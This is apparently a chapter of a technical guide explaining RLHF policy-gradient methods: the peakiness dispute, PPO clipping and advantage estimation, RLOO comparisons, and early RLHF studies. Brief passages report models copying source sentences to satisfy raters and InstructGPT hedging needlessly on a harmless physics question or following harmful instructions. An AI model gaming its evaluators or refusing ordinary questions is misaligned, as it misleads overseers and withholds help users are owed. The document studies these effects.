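MIXER did best on all three tasks, but the reward contributed more to some of these results than to others. On translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved most of the same gain without a reward. The evidence that the reward helped is clearest on headlines, where training the network on its own words without a reward made it worse.

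The gains were also specific to the metric used in training. Headlines from the network trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of ordinary next-word training. Headlines from the network trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

### The dispute over sharpening

After policy gradients became popular in machine translation, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the gains came from the rewards in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

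They attributed much of the gain to what they called the peakiness effect, in which training concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. This can happen even with a constant reward, although the baseline proof shows that the average update is then zero. If a token has probability 0.9, the program samples it nine times out of ten and raises its logit by 0.1 each time. One time in ten it samples something else and lowers the logit by 0.9. These updates cancel over many samples. In translation, however, the program rarely visits the same context more than a handful of times, so in most contexts the likely token's logit only goes up. This is the random walk that Williams described, with no drift toward the better choice.

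Choshen and colleagues simulated how far an informative reward could move a token up the ranking. They took the next-token probabilities of a real translation system, with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, and picked one token as correct. Sampling it earned a reward of 2, sampling any other token from the initial top ten earned 1, and sampling anything else earned 0. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real system, when the most probable token was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

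If this held generally, learning from human feedback could not change the preferences a model had already acquired. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) responded with a wider set of experiments. They used rewards to train systems on translating talks, starting either from a system already trained on those talks or from one trained on a different collection, WMT15. The scores below are all BLEU on talks kept out of training.

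| Training | Started on the same talks | Started on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting system | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward and average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference translations | not applicable | 29.38 |

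Minimum risk training is a related method that weighs several sampled translations of a sentence against one another, five in this case. (Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximize the expected reward, which evidently did not stop it from working.)

The second column is strong evidence against sharpening as a general explanation. The constant reward concentrated probability on the most likely tokens more than any other method in the experiment, but the translations got no better. An informative reward improved them, and adding a baseline nearly doubled the gain. This contradicts Choshen and colleagues, who had found that subtracting a baseline stopped their system from learning at all. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling more varied translations during training moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

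The first column helps to reconcile the results. A system already trained on the reference translations has little left to learn from a reward that measures closeness to them. Choshen and colleagues worked with such a system, and the gain that their constant reward matched was only 0.4 points. In the last row, imitating good demonstrations beat every form of reinforcement learning in the comparison, so the reward is most useful where people can judge text but have not written it.

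Choshen's group stood by its point about low-ranked tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) attributed the difficulty to the number of tokens to choose from. With a vocabulary of 1,000 word pieces, reinforcement learning added an average of 1.2 BLEU points across four languages, compared with 0.3 for vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000. It also moved correct tokens up from much lower ranks. But the small-vocabulary systems started out so much worse that they stayed behind after training, so shrinking the vocabulary is not a practical remedy. It worked better to keep the large vocabulary but take the final layer from BERT, a language model trained on far more text, and freeze it. Tokens with related meanings then have similar weights, so what the system learns about one carries over to others. This roughly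 tripled the gain from reinforcement learning, from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

### What a strong starting point changes

The two sides agree that a policy gradient depends on its starting model, since it can reinforce only responses that the model samples. If the model gives a good response 1% of the time, a thousand samples will contain about ten. If it gives one a billionth of the time, a thousand samples will almost certainly contain none, and even a perfect reward model would not help. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) supports this with theory for a simplified kind of language model, where efficient exploration requires the pre-trained model to "cover" near-optimal responses, or already give them a reasonable probability.

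InstructGPT started from a model that met this condition far better than the translation systems of 2015 did, so the reward mostly had to make existing behavior more frequent. On this view, sharpening is much of what RLHF is supposed to do. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) examines whether seeking out novel responses could take a model beyond sharpening, a question that has become important for reasoning models.

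Starting from a pre-trained model also reduces the noise in the gradient. When the policy samples a token with probability $p$, the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. For a random policy with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is close to 1 at every position. A trained model often gives one token a probability of 0.99, and when it samples that token the derivative is only 0.01. Most positions in a fluent response therefore contribute little, and the noise comes mainly from the few positions where several tokens were plausible.

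Ahmadian and colleagues argue on similar grounds that REINFORCE's reputation for failing on text came from experiments with random or weak starting models. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, varying a PPO setting that trades noise for bias. The model earned the highest rewards with the noisiest setting, which is unbiased, and lower rewards with settings that reduced noise by adding bias. Baselines can still help, because a proper baseline reduces noise without adding bias.

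The scores themselves, however, have to vary. If all of a policy's responses to a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves for a simple class of policies that a low spread of scores can make training arbitrarily slow. The spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The paper constructs two reward models and two groups of equally good starting policies such that each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

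### The reason given in 2017

Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for choosing policy gradients to learn from human preferences. Their reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the Atari and robot programs trained, so the same behavior could earn different rewards at different times. They wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could work in principle, but that they preferred methods "robust to changes in the reward function". Policy gradient methods had already worked on such problems.

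The preference is reasonable because REINFORCE scores fresh samples with the current reward model, updates the policy and discards them. Only the baseline carries over from earlier rewards, and an outdated baseline adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. Q-learning, the main alternative, builds up estimates of the future reward for each action, and these become wrong when the reward changes. The team did not use plain REINFORCE, so their methods were less affected by reward changes than Q-learning but still somewhat affected. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic, which also trains a network to predict future rewards. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, which limits how far each update moves the policy. With the robots they also had to adjust the bonus for randomness, since a policy that has settled into one behavior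 may explore too little when the reward changes.

The original reason for using policy gradients soon mattered less for language models, because developers began collecting comparisons in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended, and the reward model stayed fixed throughout each training run. Policy gradients still suited the task because they need only sampled responses, their scores and the gradients of their log-probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning already computes gradients of this kind.

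## Proximal policy optimization and its simpler replacements

REINFORCE uses each batch of responses for one update and then discards it. This wastes computation, because a language model has to generate every response one token at a time. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes several updates from each batch, but after the first update the responses come from an outdated version of the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) warns that repeated ordinary policy-gradient updates on the same data often damage the policy. PPO adds one mechanism to prevent this and another to reduce the noise in the gradient.

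### One round of training

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues with openly available models and published their settings. One round of their training works as follows:

1. The policy writes a summary for each of 512 Reddit posts, and the program records the probability of every token it chose.
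2. The reward model scores each finished summary.
3. The program subtracts the penalty for drifting at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.
4. A value network predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The program combines these predictions with the actual rewards to estimate an advantage for every token.
5. The program makes four updates on the batch. Each one makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and also trains the value network to predict better.
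6. The program discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy.

A full run generates 1 million summaries, which takes about 1,950 rounds and 7,800 updates. The dataset has about 117,000 posts, so the policy summarizes each one eight or nine times.

### The clipped objective

Let $s_t$ stand for the prompt and all the tokens before $y_t$. PPO compares the probability that the current policy gives a token with the probability recorded when the token was sampled:

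$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Multiplying each advantage by this ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy generated the data. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token appears in the batch two thirds as often as it would under the current policy, and a weight of 1.5 compensates. Before the first update, every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The correction is incomplete because the text before the token also came from the old policy, so it works best while the two policies are close.

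To keep them close, PPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\epsilon$ is the clip range, usually 0.2. The table works through four cases with that range.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
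| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the token's probability |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the token's probability |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

In the first row, the token was a good choice, and earlier updates on this batch have already made it 50% more probable. The smaller term is the clipped one, which stays at 1.2 if the ratio changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer affects the update. In the second row, the token was a bad choice, but it has also become 50% more probable, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same parameters. Here the smaller term is the unclipped one, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient lowers the token's probability. Without the minimum, clipping would remove this gradient too, and the token's term would not correct the increase.

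Clipping removes a token's own gradient when it would push the ratio further out of the range, but updates from other tokens can still move the ratio further. The limit is relative to the token's old probability. With the ratio capped at 1.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further upward gradient of its own once it reaches 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

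Schulman and colleagues chose this design after testing it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Repeated updates without a limit averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. A clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. They also tried a KL penalty on each update, which averaged 0.74 at its best setting. This penalty was measured from the previous round's policy rather than from a fixed reference model. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Huang and colleagues used the same clip range of 0.2 for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

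### The value network and generalized advantage estimation

The value network reads an unfinished response and predicts the total reward from that point to the end, written $V(s_t)$. If the prediction rises after a token, the token probably helped. The size of the surprise at each token is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the token's own reward and the value after the last token is zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these surprises into an advantage. With no discounting of later rewards, the formula is

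$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later prediction errors count. The three-token response used earlier had rewards of −0.069, 0 and 1.505. Suppose the value network predicts 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 before the three tokens.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Surprise | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
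|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.069 | 1.0 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.387 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.400 | −0.400 | 0.270 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 1.505 | 0.8 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

With $\lambda = 1$ the predictions in the middle cancel. Each token's advantage is then the reward that actually followed minus the prediction made before it, so the value network serves only as a baseline. This is correct on average however poor the predictions are, but it is noisy, because each advantage includes the randomness of all the tokens that follow. With $\lambda = 0$ each token's advantage depends only on its own reward and the change in the prediction after it. The second token gets a negative advantage because the prediction fell from 1.2 to 0.8, which is useful if the prediction was right and misleading if it was not. Systematic error of this kind is called bias. The 2015 paper treats bias as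 more harmful than noise, because more samples average out noise, but a biased method can reach a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, as did Huang and colleagues. At this value, the weights shrink quickly. In a 53-token summary, the surprise at the last token, where the reward model's score arrives, has a weight of only 7% in the first token's advantage. In a 200-token response, its weight is almost zero. The advantages of early tokens in a long response therefore depend mainly on the value network's predictions.

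Developers usually start the value network as a copy of the reward model, which already maps a prompt and response to a number on the right scale. According to Huang and colleagues, this gives the policy better gradients early in training and reduces drift. The copy predicts poorly until it is trained further, because the reward model was trained to score only finished responses. In one example, its scores for the unfinished text ranged from about −7 to 0.2, while the finished summary scored 0.65.

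The value network could instead share most of its parameters with the policy, as in earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because, early in training, updates to the value function could partly destroy the policy's pre-trained abilities. Separate networks clearly reached a higher reward in their tests, but they require holding another large model in memory.

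### Four large models in memory

PPO needs four models in memory, which are the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. The last two are frozen, so they need space only for their parameters, about 14 gigabytes each for 7 billion parameters at two bytes apiece. The policy and value network are being trained. With the Adam optimizer and the usual mixed-precision training, each of their parameters takes about 16 bytes, which cover two copies of the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. That is about 112 gigabytes per model, or about 252 gigabytes for all four, not counting memory for the text being processed. Removing the value network would reduce the total to about 140 gigabytes.

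Huang and colleagues trained on machines with eight H100 GPUs, but they still moved the reward and reference models into main memory when training their 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

### Settings that make runs fail or succeed

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that a published description of PPO can easily leave out. One concerns dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time it reads it. The ratios then differ from 1 before any update has happened, and the penalty for drifting becomes unreliable. (Schulman and colleagues had counted the incompatibility of PPO's predecessor with dropout as one of its drawbacks. For language models, Huang and colleagues simply turn dropout off.)

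The reward model is trained to score a response at its end-of-sequence token, so its score for a response without one is meaningless. The program gives such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the length limit. A related mistake occurs earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, where many programs pad batches with the end-of-sequence token and exclude that token from the loss. This also excludes the real end of each demonstration, so the model often does not learn to stop.

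*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) measured how much some other settings matter. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a 34-billion-parameter model trained on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The reward for a program was 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model not used in training, and the other two columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts.

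| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Normalizing means rescaling the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the penalty does not tie the policy to its starting point for the whole run. On programming tasks, PPO either improved the model's success rate or cut it by more than half, depending on these choices. The choices hardly mattered on dialogue, probably because the reward model gives every response a graded score, while a pass-or-fail test gives most attempts at a hard programming problem a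 zero. With so many zeros, a small batch may contain very few successes to learn from.

When Huang and colleagues normalized the spread of the rewards as well as the advantages, the policy wrote shorter summaries, which a GPT model acting as judge preferred less often. Some runs failed even with good settings. They trained each model size with four random seeds, and two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model. The judge preferred summaries from those two runs to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

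### The case for dropping most of it

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO solves problems that mostly do not arise in RLHF. PPO guards against large, destabilizing changes from one update to the next, which they consider unlikely when the policy starts from a strong pre-trained model. In one of their models, after the first token of a response, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

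They tested the argument by removing parts of PPO. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went slightly better without it. In the experiment described earlier, they varied $\lambda$ and found that the best value was 1, which reduces the value network to a baseline. They also prefer to treat the whole response as a single action, which leaves no partial responses for a value network to evaluate.

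The program still needs a baseline, and it can get one by sampling several responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares each of $k$ responses with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of the whole response minus its whole penalty. Suppose four responses earn 2, 1, 0 and 1.

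| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Second | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every token of the first response becomes more probable and every token of the third less probable, while the other two responses have no effect. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline satisfies the condition from the previous section that the baseline must not depend on the sampled response. Including it would do little harm. The average of all four rewards is 1, so the advantages would be 1, 0, −1 and 0, which are three quarters of their leave-one-out values.

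With two responses per prompt, RLOO raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the gap between their rewards. RLOO needs three models in memory instead of PPO's four, but it has to sample more responses per prompt.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both datasets and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogues. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each policy's responses beat the reference response in the dataset. In the table, "per-token policy gradient" is PPO without clipping or the ratio and with $\lambda$ set to 1, but still with a learned baseline for each token.

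| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Per-token policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The paper's main claim is that plain REINFORCE, in its per-token version, beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, though the win rates in the table give margins of 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points. The comparison between the table's second and third rows is more telling. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average and treating the response as one action did not lower the win rate on any of the three tests, so the value network was using memory without improving the results.

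### How far the results count against PPO

The largest margin probably reflects one PPO run more than PPO in general. On the dialogues, the PPO-trained Llama model wrote responses averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the per-token policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO. A chatbot that gives answers this short will lose most comparisons of helpfulness, whatever algorithm trained it. Ahmadian and colleagues chose PPO's learning rate from only two candidates. They also made only two gradient steps on each batch, compared with four passes in the summarization projects. Clipping has no effect on the first step and is unlikely to have much on the second, so its rarity in their experiments does not show that it would have no effect when each batch is reused more. RLOO's lead over PPO may also be partly due to the additional responses it sampled.

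Results from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* support the suspicion that PPO was poorly tuned in Ahmadian and colleagues' test. Both papers compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and both used Anthropic's dialogues, 7-billion-parameter Llama models and GPT-4 as a judge. In Ahmadian and colleagues' test, DPO beat the reference responses 61.9% of the time and PPO only 32.0%. In the other paper, PPO beat them 57% of the time, with 21% ties, and DPO 55%. When the two methods were compared directly, PPO's responses won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. The Llama models came from different generations, but that hardly explains why PPO did so much worse than DPO in one paper and better in the other.

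This reply defends PPO only against DPO, since the paper did not test RLOO. RLOO still has the advantage of needing less memory and having fewer settings to get wrong. PPO can do well when it is well tuned, but a team without the expertise to tune it may not benefit much from that.

PPO's per-token calculations could use the token-level rewards proposed in *DPO Meets PPO*. The value of PPO's complexity then depends on whether anyone can produce sufficiently accurate token-level rewards.

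### What developers use in 2026

According to Lambert's textbook chapter, early efforts to reproduce ChatGPT used PPO because OpenAI was known to have used a variant of it. REINFORCE-style methods then became more popular because they need no value network and therefore fewer processors. One of them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt and is particularly popular for reasoning tasks. *Thinking Machines Lab's Tutorial 04*, an introduction for customers of the company's training service, uses a GRPO-style loop on grade-school mathematics as the first reinforcement learning exercise. Lambert thinks that developers can tune many of these algorithms to suit a given task, and that the data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

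Although many developers have dropped the value network, they still need the ratio of probabilities. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. Large runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Many would sit idle if they all had to wait for the longest response in each batch, so some keep sampling while others train. The responses used for training then often come from a slightly older policy. Sampling and training also run on different software, which can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the parameters are identical.

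In principle, weighting each response by the ratio of its two probabilities corrects for such a mismatch. But this ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. If the two programs' probabilities had a ratio of 1.01 on every token of a 1,000-token response, its weight would be about 21,000. Truncated importance sampling, a common remedy, caps the weights, which limits the noise but makes the correction inexact.

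*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another effect of the mismatch. The proof that a baseline does no harm relies on the average gradient of the log-probability being zero, which holds only for responses sampled from the policy itself. In the earlier example of two equally probable responses, the gradients on the first logit were 0.5 and −0.5. If the sampling program draws the first response 60% of the time instead of 50%, the average becomes

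$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.1.$$

Even equal rewards for both responses would then push the policy toward the first. Score centering corrects for this drift. "Score" here means the gradient of a log-probability, as in statistics, and has nothing to do with the reward model. In tests on number puzzles and mathematics with models of 0.6 and 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or beat the best weighting methods, and combining it with weighting gave further gains. Lambert already lists commercial uses, including StableReinforce, a method in Thinking Machines Lab's training service.

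## What the experiments of 2017 to 2022 found

Over five years, five studies extended RLHF from simulated robots to chatbots. Paul Christiano worked on the first four, and Dario Amodei on all except InstructGPT. The later studies often tried to fix problems that some of the same researchers had found in the earlier ones.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Task | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
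| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | networks starting from random parameters | simulated robots, Atari games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | continuing stories, summarizing | 5,000 to 60,000 choices among four responses |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | summarizing Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
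| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | customers' requests | about 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 rankings |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters | open-ended conversation | about 162,000 comparisons |

### A backflip from an hour of feedback

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a task without seeing its score. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with known rewards, which they hid from the program and used only to measure its performance. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Robot simulations normally stop when the robot falls over, which would have revealed to the program that falling is bad, so the researchers removed these early endings.

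The reward model scored each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of its moments' scores. The learner therefore got feedback at every step, unlike a language model that receives one score at the end of a response.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks. Human comparisons were usually a little less useful than simulated ones that followed the true reward exactly. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, for which human comparisons worked better because the researchers had asked people to favor clips in which it was "standing upright".

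Results on Atari games were mixed. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated comparisons brought the program close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the program improved but never reached that level. With human feedback, it failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the reinforcement learning method the researchers used for comparison. A program driving at random seldom passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward passing.

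In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), people judged less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. At US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips cost about $36, while the computing for one run cost about $25. The paper concluded that cutting human time further would bring diminishing returns.

They then taught behaviors for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the program playing Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

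The evidence for these new behaviors is thin. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching. Every result with human feedback, including those on the standard tasks, came from a single run, whereas the results with simulated feedback were averaged over three or five runs. The backflip shows that the method can work on a goal that is hard to put into a formula, but one run can't show how often the method succeeds.

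### Better style, copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a pre-trained language model. Given a few lines from a novel, the model generated four continuations of 24 tokens each, and raters picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive one. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model's text was preferred to the untuned model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, each decided by a majority of three raters. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

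Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained on the product-review classifier described earlier 77% of the time. Even for something as simple as cheerfulness, then, people's judgments contained information that the ready-made classifier lacked.

Summarization needed far more labels and gave a stranger result. The table shows how often raters preferred the policy trained on 60,000 labels. That policy started from plain GPT-2 and was trained without human-written summaries.

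| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy easily beat the human-written summaries but lost to a rule that copies the first three sentences. The policy had also learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It was somewhat selective about where it copied from. Its summaries opened with a Reddit post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "okay". This selectivity may not come from the human feedback, since untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

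Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which often swapped names or joined unrelated sentences. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying was a reasonable way to satisfy those instructions.

The study's main weakness is that raters from the same pool supplied the training labels and graded the results. The policy's 96% win rate over human writers therefore shows only that it satisfied these raters, and the researchers did not share the raters' judgment.

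### Summaries that beat the human-written ones

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarizing Reddit posts, with larger models and the closer supervision of raters described earlier. The reference summaries came from the people who had written the posts. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to these references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

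When raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The policy also did better on accuracy and coherence, but it improved most on coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes.

Longer summaries can cover the important points more easily, and the policies had learned to write near the upper length limit. The researchers had expected this and kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that the lengths would overlap enough for a fair comparison. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and its supervised counterpart. Adjusting for length lowered the policy's win rate against the references by about five points, to roughly 65%. Most of the gain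 therefore did not come from length, though a reader who wants brevity would value the gain less.

The policies also worked on news articles, which they had never trained on. The larger policy scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, with summaries about half as long. This is impressive given that about two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships.

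The news references were weak, though. Raters gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7 and gave an article's first three sentences 6.23, or about 5.68 after adjustment for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the opening sentences had scored much higher than the reference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The references were originally highlights on news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. The raters of 2019 may therefore have had good reason to prefer copied sentences for news. The better-trained raters of 2020 gave simple copying low scores for Reddit posts.

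These results were expensive. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time.

### From one task to customers' requests

InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed, so Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

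Such prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, with similar results. They also added introductory text to the original prompts to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best introduction, and the team used the one that the reward model favored. The largest InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with this introduction.

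Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not simply learned its trainers' quirks. It also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either.

InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness were uneven. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing, it invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and gave explanations it attributed to "some experts". It could also be too cautious. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect that it hedged because they had told raters to reward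 humility about what one knows.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, about as many with no such instruction, and far more when both were told to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3 when tested on pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, where an unbiased model would give both versions equal probability. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made its probabilities less equal. It seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

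The researchers thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it would follow harmful instructions. It did so because they had put helpfulness first during training. The win rates are also limited because they reflect the judgments of raters, not of the customers who wrote the prompts.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness at once. In one kind of conversation, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. The data came in three batches, mostly from 52-billion-parameter models.

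| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several responses, usually 16, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the data. A reward model trained on comparisons for only one of them did much worse than guessing on comparisons for the other. The robbery example shows why, since the response with the most useful advice is also the most harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison can learn to recognize which sort of request it has been given, and larger models did this better. Making the harm comparisons count ten times as much reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

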